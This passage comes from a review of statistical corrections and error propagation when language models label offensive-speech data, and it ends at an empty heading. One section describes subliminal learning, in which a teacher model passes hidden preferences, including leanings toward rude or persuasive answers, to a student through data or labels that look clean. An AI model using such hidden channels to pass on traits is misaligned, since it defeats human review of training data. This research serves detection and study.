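If a researcher needs only a total, a random sample of human labels can correct it without repairing each item. The method takes the average of the model's labels and subtracts the model's average error on the sample:

corrected share = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − yⱼ)

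Here f is the model's label (1 for offensive, 0 for harmless) and y is the human label. The first average covers all N texts, and the second covers the n texts that people also labelled.

Suppose a model flags 40% of 10,000 posts as offensive, and people label a random 200 of them with these results:

| | Model: offensive | Model: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: offensive | 58 | 2 | 60 |
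| People: harmless | 22 | 118 | 140 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The model wrongly flagged 22 posts as offensive and missed 2 offensive ones. It therefore overcounted by 20 posts out of 200, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected share of offensive posts is 40 − 10 = 30%.

The human labels alone also give 30%, since 60 of the 200 posts are offensive, but including the model's labels reduces the margin of error. For the human labels alone, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200), or 6.4 points. The margin for the corrected estimate depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. Their variance is 24/200 − 0.10² = 0.11, lower than the 0.21 for the human labels because the model is right about most posts. Adding a small term because the 10,000 posts are themselves a sample gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.11/200 + 0.24/10,000), or 4.7 points. Human labels alone would need about 366 posts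 to be as precise, 166 more than the 200 used here.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias cancels because its average on the sample and its average on the remaining texts estimate the same quantity. This requires a random sample. If people labelled only posts that looked doubtful, the model's error rate on those posts would be a poor guide to its error rate on the rest.

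A later version gives the model's labels a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which applies the full correction. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the margin to 4.2 points. A poor model gets a weight near zero, so it does little harm. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs. If the model's predictions carry no information, the study needs as many human labels as it would without a model.

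### Comparing groups

Researchers usually want to compare groups, and a model's errors can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 30% of posts are offensive in each of two groups of 5,000, and a model catches all of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in one group and 14% in the other. The model is at least 90% accurate in both groups, yet the measured rates are 37% and 39.8%. That difference passes the usual test of significance, and labelling more posts makes the false result look more certain.

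Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends the correction to such comparisons. It replaces each text's label with

ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − gᵢ)

where g is a prediction of the human label, S is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. Each human label therefore also represents similar texts that nobody checked. A researcher can then run an ordinary regression (a calculation of how an outcome varies with other facts) on the new values.

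This method allows people to label doubtful texts more often, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Rahman and colleagues' samples meet this condition, so their estimate of how common toxicity is on GitHub can be corrected in the same way. In their dataset, 0.76% of conversations are labeled toxic. Removing the estimated 27 false alarms and adding the 102 missed cases raises this to 0.82%.

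The correction assumes that the human labels are right. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax that assumption by adding expert review. Ordinary annotators label a random sample of texts, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's labels correct the annotators' labels, which in turn correct the model's. In simulations and in tests based on Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the annotators' labels contained useful information.

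The expert can focus on texts where the annotators disagree, but must also review some where they agree. Ocampo and colleagues' judge reviewed no texts on which the annotators agreed, so their labels couldn't be used for this kind of correction. The method still treats the expert's answer as correct, so more labels won't reveal a bias that the expert shares with the annotators and the model.

### "LLM hacking"

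Baumann and colleagues measured how often uncorrected model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks, with several prompts for each task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using human labels. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

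The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Each figure is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o, 26% of the differences that the human labels did not support appeared significant, and 36% of the real differences disappeared or reversed. Some combinations of model and prompt labeled a task accurately, with an F1 of 93%, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

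A dishonest researcher could easily exploit this. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. The researchers recommend that authors register their model and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

They also report that human agreement on a task did not predict how often models led to wrong conclusions. This is weak evidence, because they had already removed most of the texts on which people disagreed. Many tasks therefore had perfect agreement, leaving little variation to compare.

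Using human labels for some texts and uncorrected model labels for the rest still produced false findings in 30% to 38% of cases. Using only a random sample of 100 human labels reduced this to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also lowered the rate considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that has people label more of the texts on which a model seems likely to be wrong, brought it down to the intended 5%. But the corrected estimates also missed many real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than the uncorrected mixtures did, because an accurate margin of error is wider and can hide small differences.

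On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the best results, with about 20% of conclusions wrong. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because many datasets were so small that 1,000 labels could be more than half of the data, and because the full set of human labels defined the right answer. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and better ones would make the correction more useful.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

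Wang and Li, whose comparison of model probabilities with people's votes is described earlier, used the same three models to test whether keeping the probabilities also improves statistical corrections. For each of three datasets, they repeatedly drew a sample of human labels, used it to correct the regression, and measured how far the result was from the regression on all the human labels.

Keeping the probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The error fell by 3% to 21% when the researchers used the model's output directly, as in basic prediction-powered inference, and by 0.6% to 4% with design-based supervised learning, which first uses the human labels to learn how to interpret that output. Without human correction, probabilities were better in only five of the nine combinations.

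The hate speech results, which compare comments from different platforms, show how much the error depends on the method. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. Every method except the uncorrected one uses 300 human-labelled comments, and the model results use probabilities.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
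| Model only, uncorrected | 4.62 | 5.16 | 3.84 |
| Basic prediction-powered correction | 5.78 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 |

Design-based supervised learning did better than human labels alone with all three models, which is more encouraging than Baumann and colleagues' results. The basic correction did worse than human labels alone with two of them, probably because it gives the model's output full weight. For Luna and Qwen, the uncorrected labels had the lowest error because their bias happened to be smaller than the random error that a correction based on 300 comments introduces. A researcher couldn't have known this without the full set of human labels, and collecting more model labels would not have removed the bias.

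Keeping the probabilities saved a modest amount of human work for hate speech. With 150 labelled comments, it saved an estimated 5.7% of the human labels for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen and almost none for Luna. Keeping them takes no extra human work, so there is little reason to discard them.

### Why this doesn't repair training data

Correcting the total leaves the wrong labels in place. In the invented example, 22 of the 80 flagged posts in the sample were harmless, which suggests that about 1,100 of the model's 4,000 flags are wrong. The model also missed about 100 offensive posts. Subtracting the difference, 1,000 posts, lowers the estimated share of offensive posts from 40% to 30%. But a student model learns from the label on each post, and the estimate doesn't show which 1,100 flags to remove.

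Design-based supervised learning assigns each text a value that is useful for calculating averages but may not describe that text. In the simplest version, each post's prediction g is the model's own label. Each post in the example had a 2% chance of human review, so the difference between the human label and the model's label is multiplied by 50 for reviewed posts. A reviewed post that is harmless but was flagged by the model gets the value 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49, and a reviewed offensive post that the model missed gets 0 + 50 × (1 − 0) = 50. Every other post keeps the model's label, right or wrong. The average of all 10,000 values is exactly 0.30, but −49 is meaningless as a description of one post. A regression with a few coefficients can average such values out, but a language model with billions of parameters could memorise them.

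Explanations are even harder to correct this way, because researchers can't subtract an average error from text. If a sample shows that 5% of explanations name the wrong target group, a researcher can report the rate, but someone still has to find and rewrite each wrong explanation.

The sample can at least show which labels to check. In the example, most of the errors are false alarms, so people could review the 4,000 flagged posts and skip the other 6,000. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 5 cents per judgement, and at that rate one judgement per post would cost about $200. If the reviewers were always right, this would remove all of the roughly 1,100 false alarms and leave about 100 missed posts, reducing the share of wrong labels from 12% to 1%.

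## What a model learns from another model's annotations

Checking and correction never remove every wrong annotation, so a student model always learns from a mixture of right and wrong ones. The harm the wrong ones do depends largely on whether they follow a pattern. A model learns regularities in its training data, so it can learn a mistake that recurs in the same kind of text just as it learns a correct judgement.

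### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a fifth of the labels in a training set are wrong, and the set includes sincere compliments about someone's English. If the errors are random, about 80% of the compliments still have the label "harmless". A student model that learns the more common label for each kind of text will judge them all correctly. More data makes it more likely that the correct label is the more common one. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones 5.8% of the time with five such compliments, but only 0.04% of the time with 25.

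Now suppose the teacher labels every such compliment "offensive" and makes few other mistakes. The overall error rate can still be a fifth, but the student will learn that these compliments are offensive whether it sees five or 25,000.

Random errors do some damage too, because a large student model can memorise single wrong labels rather than learn the majority label. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured the difference between random and systematic errors. Their student was a model with 395 million parameters that sorts messages, such as support requests, by choosing from a list of options. Another language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training messages. Khan and Misri replaced some labels with wrong ones and tested the student on 1,065 other messages. For the systematic errors, they replaced a label with the wrong option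 that correctly trained students ranked highest.

| Labels replaced | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, with the most confusable option | 79.4% |

Systematic errors in 20% of the labels therefore did almost as much harm as random errors in 40%. More data also reduced the harm from random errors, as expected from the example. Replacing 20% of labels at random lowered the student's score by 5.6 percentage points when it trained on half the messages and by 3.4 points when it trained on all of them.

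Each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to find the most confusable options, which may exaggerate the harm. But their systematic errors were mild. About 80% of the labels for each option were still right, whereas a teacher that flags every compliment leaves no correctly labeled compliments to learn from.

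Errors by language models seem closer to the systematic kind. When a second model labelled Khan and Misri's test messages, it disagreed with the existing label 33 times. In 16 of those it picked the most confusable option, against about nine expected by chance. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) also reports that errors in model-written labels reflect relationships between the classes. With only two labels, such as "offensive" and "harmless", each text has just one possible wrong label, so an error is systematic if it keeps affecting the same kind of text.

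Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove for a class of statistical models that a student imitating a biased teacher keeps a fixed amount of error, however many examples it receives. In their alternative, the teacher estimates the student's errors on examples with known answers, and the student corrects itself in repeated rounds. This removes the persistent error in their setting. For offensive speech, the known answers would have to come from people.

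### CHARM, a student of GPT-3.5

COBRACORPUS allows a direct comparison between a teacher model and its students. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of FLAN-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on about 31,000 of its frames. They called the result CHARM (Context-aware Harm Reasoning Model) and used the 3-billion-parameter version by default. They held back about 1,000 frames for testing, with no statement appearing in both the training and test sets.

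The student model receives the speaker, listener, situation and statement as one piece of text and writes the seven explanation fields in order. As with Sap and colleagues' models, training rewards it for reproducing the annotations even when they are wrong.

Zhou and colleagues first compared the students' wording with GPT-3.5's on the held-back frames, using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest student averaged 45.4, and the largest, about 140 times larger, averaged only 49.8. The default version scored 64.7 on the speaker's intent but 26.8 on the cognitive reaction, which people can describe in many ways.

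Raters unanimously accepted 75.46% of the explanations from the student model's default version, on a sample of 100 frames, and 84% of GPT-3.5's, on a separate sample of 567. GPT-3.5 probably wrote the more acceptable explanations, but the student's sample is so small that the real gap could be much smaller or larger than nine points.

The order was reversed on the counterfactual test, where the same remark appears in an offensive and a harmless setting. Both students that Zhou and colleagues tested with contexts were more accurate than GPT-3.5. The published figures include precision and recall but no false-alarm rates. Because half of the test items are harmless, the false-alarm rate follows from

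false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the 3-billion-parameter student, this gives 0.988 × 0.400/0.600, or about 66%. For the 11-billion-parameter student, it gives 0.965 × 0.358/0.642, or about 54%.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 99.4% | 89% |
| CHARM, 3 billion, no contexts | 50.0% | 72.3% | 72% |
| CHARM, 3 billion | 66.5% | 98.8% | 66% |
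| CHARM, 11 billion | 71.4% | 96.5% | 54% |

The 3-billion-parameter student recognised about 59 of the 172 harmless items, compared with 19 for GPT-3.5, and missed only one more offensive item than GPT-3.5 did. The largest student recognised about 80 harmless items and missed five more offensive ones than GPT-3.5. The gap between the two students could be due to chance, but their lead over GPT-3.5 on harmless items is too large for chance to explain.

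The version without contexts raised fewer false alarms than GPT-3.5 only because it flagged fewer remarks of every kind, including offensive ones, so a lower false-alarm rate isn't enough on its own.

In two of the published examples, the default student correctly labeled the professor's "You're so articulate" and the friend's advice about hair as harmless, though GPT-3.5 had flagged both. But it still labeled "That's a good girl" as offensive when a parent said it to praise a daughter.

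### How a student can beat its teacher

Students outperform their teachers in other tasks too. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization when the teacher is the weaker model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student whose accuracy rises from 60% to 75% after it learns from a teacher that is 70% accurate. The paper attributes this to the two models having learned different things. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proposes three mechanisms, including a similar one in which the student learns the easy features of the task from the teacher and gets the harder ones from its own broader pretraining.

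This explanation fits CHARM less well because the students in that research are usually the more capable models, whereas FLAN-T5 is older and probably much smaller than GPT-3.5. FLAN-T5 may still have encoded useful information that GPT-3.5 didn't apply, but no experiment shows this.

Another possibility is that the student failed to copy some of the teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses this for simple linear students, which inherit the errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. A teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how good its student will be. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

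Filtering could explain CHARM's results, although this is conjecture. GPT-3.5's answers probably depended partly on which worked examples its prompt contained. CHARM was trained without those examples, so it couldn't learn how they influenced each answer. It would instead have learned something like GPT-3.5's average answer, in which the influence of particular examples partly cancels out. CHARM was also tested without the prompts that Zhou and colleagues suspect misled GPT-3.5.

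The word-overlap scores fit this idea loosely. The 11-billion-parameter student matched GPT-3.5's wording in the offensiveness field slightly less closely than the 780-million-parameter one did (47.5 against 50.2), yet it was the most accurate model on the counterfactual test. One could test the idea by giving GPT-3.5 each remark several times with different examples and taking its most common verdict. If that verdict were as accurate as the student's, averaging would be a good explanation. But OpenAI has retired the original teacher, so researchers can no longer run this test on it.

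Averaging would not remove a tendency that GPT-3.5 showed regardless of the examples. Both students still flagged more than half of the harmless items. They probably learned much of this tendency from the corpus, in which every statement was tagged "offensive" and GPT-3.5 would seldom have written "harmless". Some of it may also have come from FLAN-T5, which wrongly flagged most counterspeech in Melis and colleagues' tests without training on COBRACORPUS. A counterfactual test of FLAN-T5 before fine-tuning would help separate the two causes.

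A student's advantage over its teacher can also disappear when the teacher relies on a misleading cue. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of a weak teacher that tells cows from camels by whether the background is pasture or desert, and so can mislabel unusual cases such as a cow in a desert. In their theoretical model, the student beats the teacher, given enough labels, if unusual cases are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels.

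In offensive-speech detection, the mention of a minority can act like the desert background. A teacher trained mostly on forums where such mentions accompany abuse might label ordinary news comments offensive, even though most mentions there are harmless. This is only an analogy, because the theorem covers a much simpler model, but it is a reason to check the labels again whenever the source of the posts changes.

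As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, which improved results on several image benchmarks. The method depends on confident answers being right more often, which is less certain when a language model wrote the labels.

### Confident mistakes in the TikTok study

Hakimi and colleagues examined how the source of the labels affects a student model's errors as well as its accuracy. They trained four small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, on labels from people, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested the classifiers on about 1,000 comments labeled by a majority vote of human annotators.

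Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from each source had an average macro F1 of 0.73 with human labels, 0.74 with GPT-5.2's and 0.71 with Qwen's. The table compares the classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels with those trained on the full sets of nearly 25,000 model labels. Its F1 scores and ratios are averages over the four classifiers, and the last column gives the range.

| Training labels | Macro F1 | False alarms per miss | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
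|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.73 | 2.1 | 2–14% |
| All from GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 11–30% |
| All from Qwen3.5 | 0.74 | 3.2 | 21–39% |

One classifier, german-bert, was an exception to the averages. It scored 0.740 when trained on human labels and 0.718 when trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, and adding more GPT-5.2 labels lowered its score.

Models trained on GPT-5.2's labels had the same balance between false alarms and misses as models trained on human labels, while those trained on Qwen's labels produced more false alarms relative to misses. A check of Qwen's labels suggests that the models learned this tendency from them. An expert labelled 120 comments without seeing any earlier labels and disagreed with Qwen on 29 of them. In 26 of the 29, Qwen had flagged a comment that the expert considered acceptable. According to the expert's notes, Qwen repeatedly treated vague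 comments as being about immigrants and criticism of immigration policy as hostility to people.

GPT-5.2 also made systematic errors. It labeled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen did so 55 points more often. Few comments are on this topic, so the errors barely affect the overall scores, and a team that looked only at F1 would miss them. A moderation tool with this fault could suppress ordinary arguments about border policy.

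The last column matters most for human review. Many moderation systems act automatically when a classifier is confident and send only doubtful cases to people. Each classifier in the study made roughly 200 errors on the test set. If moderators reviewed every comment scored at or below 90% confidence, they would miss 4 to 28 of 200 errors when the classifier was trained on human labels, 22 to 60 when it was trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and 42 to 78 when it was trained on Qwen's.

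Review is likely to miss a teacher model's systematic errors. If a teacher always wrongly flags complaints about border policy, the student's training data contains no sign that those labels are in doubt, so the student can learn the mistake with full confidence. The review then finds mostly other kinds of errors. If the team retrains the student on the corrected cases, the confident mistakes stay in the training data, and as the number of corrections falls, the team may wrongly conclude that the student is nearly free of errors.

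But the comparison doesn't prove that machine-written labels cause overconfidence by themselves. The model-trained classifiers had more than six times as many labels, which could also increase confidence. The human training labels came from six people, with one person judging each comment, so some of the variation was noise. Khan and Misri found that random label errors make a student less confident. With 20% of labels wrong, its average confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy, compared with 6.6 points above when the labels were clean. Comparing the confidence of classifiers trained on equal numbers of labels would narrow down the cause.

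Overconfidence is also easier to fix if it raises every confidence score by a similar amount. Instead of using a fixed cutoff, a team could then have people review the 20% of comments with the lowest scores, which would be the same comments with or without the overconfidence. This won't help if the student's confidence is as high on its systematic mistakes as on its correct answers. Teams can find such mistakes only by reviewing some high-confidence decisions too, preferably chosen at random.

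### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

A reader can find the errors discussed so far by reading enough of the annotations. A possible exception is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original result, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher with a preference for some animal generates sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything else. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then tends to prefer the same animal.

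If this happened readily in annotation, a student model could acquire an unwanted leaning even if people had approved every explanation in the dataset. Researchers dispute how readily it happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged, but vanished when the whole model was fine-tuned. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chat model. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 19.9% with a different one.

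Tang and colleagues later also found the effect with full fine-tuning, in a model of 160 million parameters, so LoRA isn't necessary. They found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures too, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, only 14% of students did so, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

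These results suggest that the risk for COBRACORPUS is small, because GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 belong to different families. The risk is higher when a developer uses a large model to annotate data for a smaller version of the same model. Explanations can also carry more hidden signals than labels can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which is more like explanations than number sequences are.

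A teacher model can also pass on a trait through its labels, without writing any of the text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, report uneven but measurable transfer when a biased model only chose between number sequences written by the student. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote invented syllables or numbers and learned from the scores of a judge that had been instructed or trained to like one animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, 17 showed reliable transfer and two failed a basic validity check.

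The effects were small. The shift that Kim and Choi use as an illustration changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But when they replaced the animal preferences with a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these preferences also transferred to the student's answers. These preferences are closer to what a developer of a moderation tool would worry about.

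A model can pass on a trait by choosing which texts a student model sees, so human-written text isn't a complete safeguard. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes experiments with existing collections of paired answers, including some from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A model told to love owls scored the pairs, and the students trained on those that best matched its preference. For Stack Exchange, they saw only the top 5% of pairs with a positive score. Annotation projects also use models to select data. The HARE team, for instance, discarded explanations whose verdicts didn't match the human label. Their filter was much less selective than the one in the owl experiment and had an ordinary purpose, so any hidden transfer would probably be weaker.

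None of these experiments trained a student to classify offensive speech from a model's labels. For now, the transfer of visible mistakes is a much better documented problem than transfer through a hidden channel. If a teacher labels compliments as insults, its student can learn that error directly from the labels.

### Repeated training on model output

A student's annotations can in turn train another model. When researchers repeat this with models that generate text or images, quality can decline from one generation to the next, which they call model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the 2024 result that made the problem widely known, that models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the real data. It also describes the main reply, which is to train each new model on the original real data and the output of all previous generations.

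Researchers disagree about how well mixing real data with generated data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites studies in which the error levels off when both kinds of data accumulate, but also arguments that accumulation only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, but cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that biased estimation speeds up collapse and that regularly adding new real data prevents it.

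Most annotation projects are far from this kind of loop. In HateCOT and the TikTok study, models annotated posts written mainly or entirely by people, so the posts keep their natural variety even if the annotations are poor. COBRACORPUS is closer, because its text had already passed through two models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, before CHARM learned from it. Its speakers are generic, which is a loss of variety, although it occurred in a single step.

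Labels can drift even when people wrote the texts. Suppose a teacher wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts, and each new student keeps its teacher's false alarms and adds 5% of the harmless posts that were still labelled correctly. After five generations, the false-alarm rate would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.95⁵, or about 30%. The rate doesn't have to rise, since CHARM's was lower than GPT-3.5's. But Li and Cai prove that predictions on unlabelled data, even an unlimited amount, can't always show whether a student has improved on its teacher. In their example, two cases can't be told apart without true labels, yet training on the teacher's labels helps in one and does harm in the other.

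When a model labels the data, adding more human-written posts preserves the variety of the texts but doesn't remove the model's labeling mistakes. To stop the labels from drifting, each generation needs some new labels from people who haven't seen the model's answers.

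## When the same model labels the data and sets the test

A test can reveal a student model's mistakes only if the reference labels don't contain the same mistakes. They probably do if the teacher model that annotated the training data also labelled the test. Circularity means using a model's judgements, or those of a model derived from it, to train, check or grade that same model.

Suppose a test contains 100 remarks, and 20 of them are sincere compliments that the teacher wrongly labels offensive. The teacher labels the other 80 correctly. Student A has learned the teacher's mistake, and student B has not.

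| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments judged correctly | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Other remarks judged correctly | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Accuracy against correct labels | 72% | 96% |
| Accuracy against the teacher's labels | 92% | 76% |

Student B is better on both kinds of remark, but the teacher's labels put student A ahead by 16 points. For yes-or-no labels, the distortion is

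measured accuracy − true accuracy = (m − c) / N

Here N is the number of test items. Among the items with a wrong test label, m is the number the student gets wrong and c is the number it gets right. The distortion is +20 points for student A and −20 points for student B. A larger test of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A perfect student would score 80% on this test, below student A. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), which is about search engines, argues more generally that a test labelled by a model can't measure performance above that model's level.

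On the counterfactual test, GPT-3.5 called 324 of the 344 pairs offensive, while the largest version of CHARM, a model trained on GPT-3.5's annotations, called about 258 offensive. If GPT-3.5's verdicts had been the reference labels, a program that flagged every pair would have scored 94%, and CHARM could have scored at most 81%. People labelled the test instead, which is why it could show that CHARM did better than GPT-3.5.

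### Word overlap with GPT-3.5

The word-overlap scores that Zhou and colleagues gave CHARM have the same weakness, because GPT-3.5's explanations were the reference. Besides ROUGE-L, they used BLEU-2, which is based on the share of the student's single words and word pairs that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A common form is

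F = 2L / (a + b)

where L is the length of that series and a and b are the lengths of the two texts.

GPT-3.5, the teacher model, invented this explanation of the professor's compliment: "It implies that people of color are not typically articulate". A student model that repeated the invention by writing "It implies that Black people are not articulate" would score 2 × 7/(8 + 10), or 78 out of 100. One that wrote "It implies that the student spoke well" would score 2 × 3/(7 + 10), or 35.

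Zhou and colleagues' results for three versions of CHARM show how far word overlap can depart from human judgement.

| Version | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Accepted by all three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without contexts | 33.0 | 47.6 | 66.54% |
| Trained with contexts, tested without | 31.0 | 45.0 | 70.82% |
| Trained and tested with contexts | 35.7 | 49.5 | 75.46% |

The middle version scored lowest on both overlap measures, but the raters ranked the version without any contexts last. The raters saw only 100 frames, so their four-point preference could be chance. The first and third versions give a clearer comparison. They differ by only 1.9 points on ROUGE-L, but on the human-labelled counterfactual test one did no better than chance and the other was 66.5% accurate. Overlap scores can confirm that a student model has learned to imitate its teacher, but they are a poor measure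 of how well it understands context.

### A measured example from search engines

Researchers have measured circularity most directly in web search, where a test needs labels for how relevant each passage is to a query. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) used data from a 2024 competition with 75 search systems. The organisers had collected relevance labels from people and from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade passages.

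Clarke and Dietz used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings that the two sets of labels produced. τ equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Among the top 60 systems, τ was 0.84, so the rankings disagreed on about 8% of pairs.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to sort its results. The systems also improved by human judgement, so using the tool inside a search engine is reasonable. But UMBRELA's labels could no longer measure the improvement properly. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human labels. The two sets of labels now disagreed on the order of 18% of pairs of systems. Among the top five systems, τ was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order.

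The simulation is an extreme case because it used exactly the same labels for sorting and scoring. People had judged only 27 queries, so the order of the top five is uncertain. But the scores are inflated by too much for sampling error to be the cause.

### Perspective as filter, labeller and grader

The best-documented case in toxicity research involves Perspective, the service mentioned earlier, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It was free and fast, scored short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Hartmann also led the audit of five moderation services described earlier.

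Eighteen of the 241 papers criticise Perspective or its use. The researchers sorted the other 223 by purpose.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other detection software | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement of online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering of text before pretraining | 29 |

Developers including Google and DeepMind used Perspective to flag and remove text from their pretraining data, the very large body of text that a language model learns from in its first stage of training. Researchers also used its scores as training labels for toxicity classifiers and for methods that steer a language model away from toxic output. They then graded the resulting models with Perspective or with tests that it had labelled.

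Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and posts about LGBTQIA+ people. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If Perspective flags a harmless post like this, the filter removes it from the pretraining text. A classifier trained on Perspective's labels learns to flag such posts too, and if Perspective also supplies the test labels, the test counts these errors as correct.

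The effect on a chatbot is harder to see. A chatbot that has read little African-American English may understand it badly and rarely write it. Perspective rates some harmless text in the dialect as toxic, so it would tend to give that chatbot a better toxicity score.

Perspective's scores also changed without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examines RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. Researchers test a language model by having it continue the openings and scoring the continuations with Perspective. The dataset's creators had scored the openings themselves by September 2020, and 21,744 counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, only 11,676 did. They report a 49% fall, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but these two counts give 46%.

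The update also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by the share of their output that Perspective classified as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output, 24 models changed rank, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd. A method for reducing toxicity published months earlier dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% on one toxicity measure, so part of its apparent advantage over older methods came from comparing new scores with old ones.

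The newer scores may well be more accurate, but researchers couldn't tell which version of Perspective had produced a published score. They also won't be able to rescore any text after Google closes Perspective on 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to score new text.

Hartmann and colleagues describe their evidence for the self-reinforcing loop as qualitative. They document Perspective's biases and its use at each stage, but they don't measure how much bias a model picks up from the filter or how much this raises the model's score. Unlike GPT-3.5 in the annotation projects, Perspective is a classifier trained on human labels, and it writes no contexts or explanations. Some of its errors may therefore come from the people who labelled its training data, but Jigsaw published too little about those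 people and their instructions for outsiders to find out.

### Language models as judges of their own output

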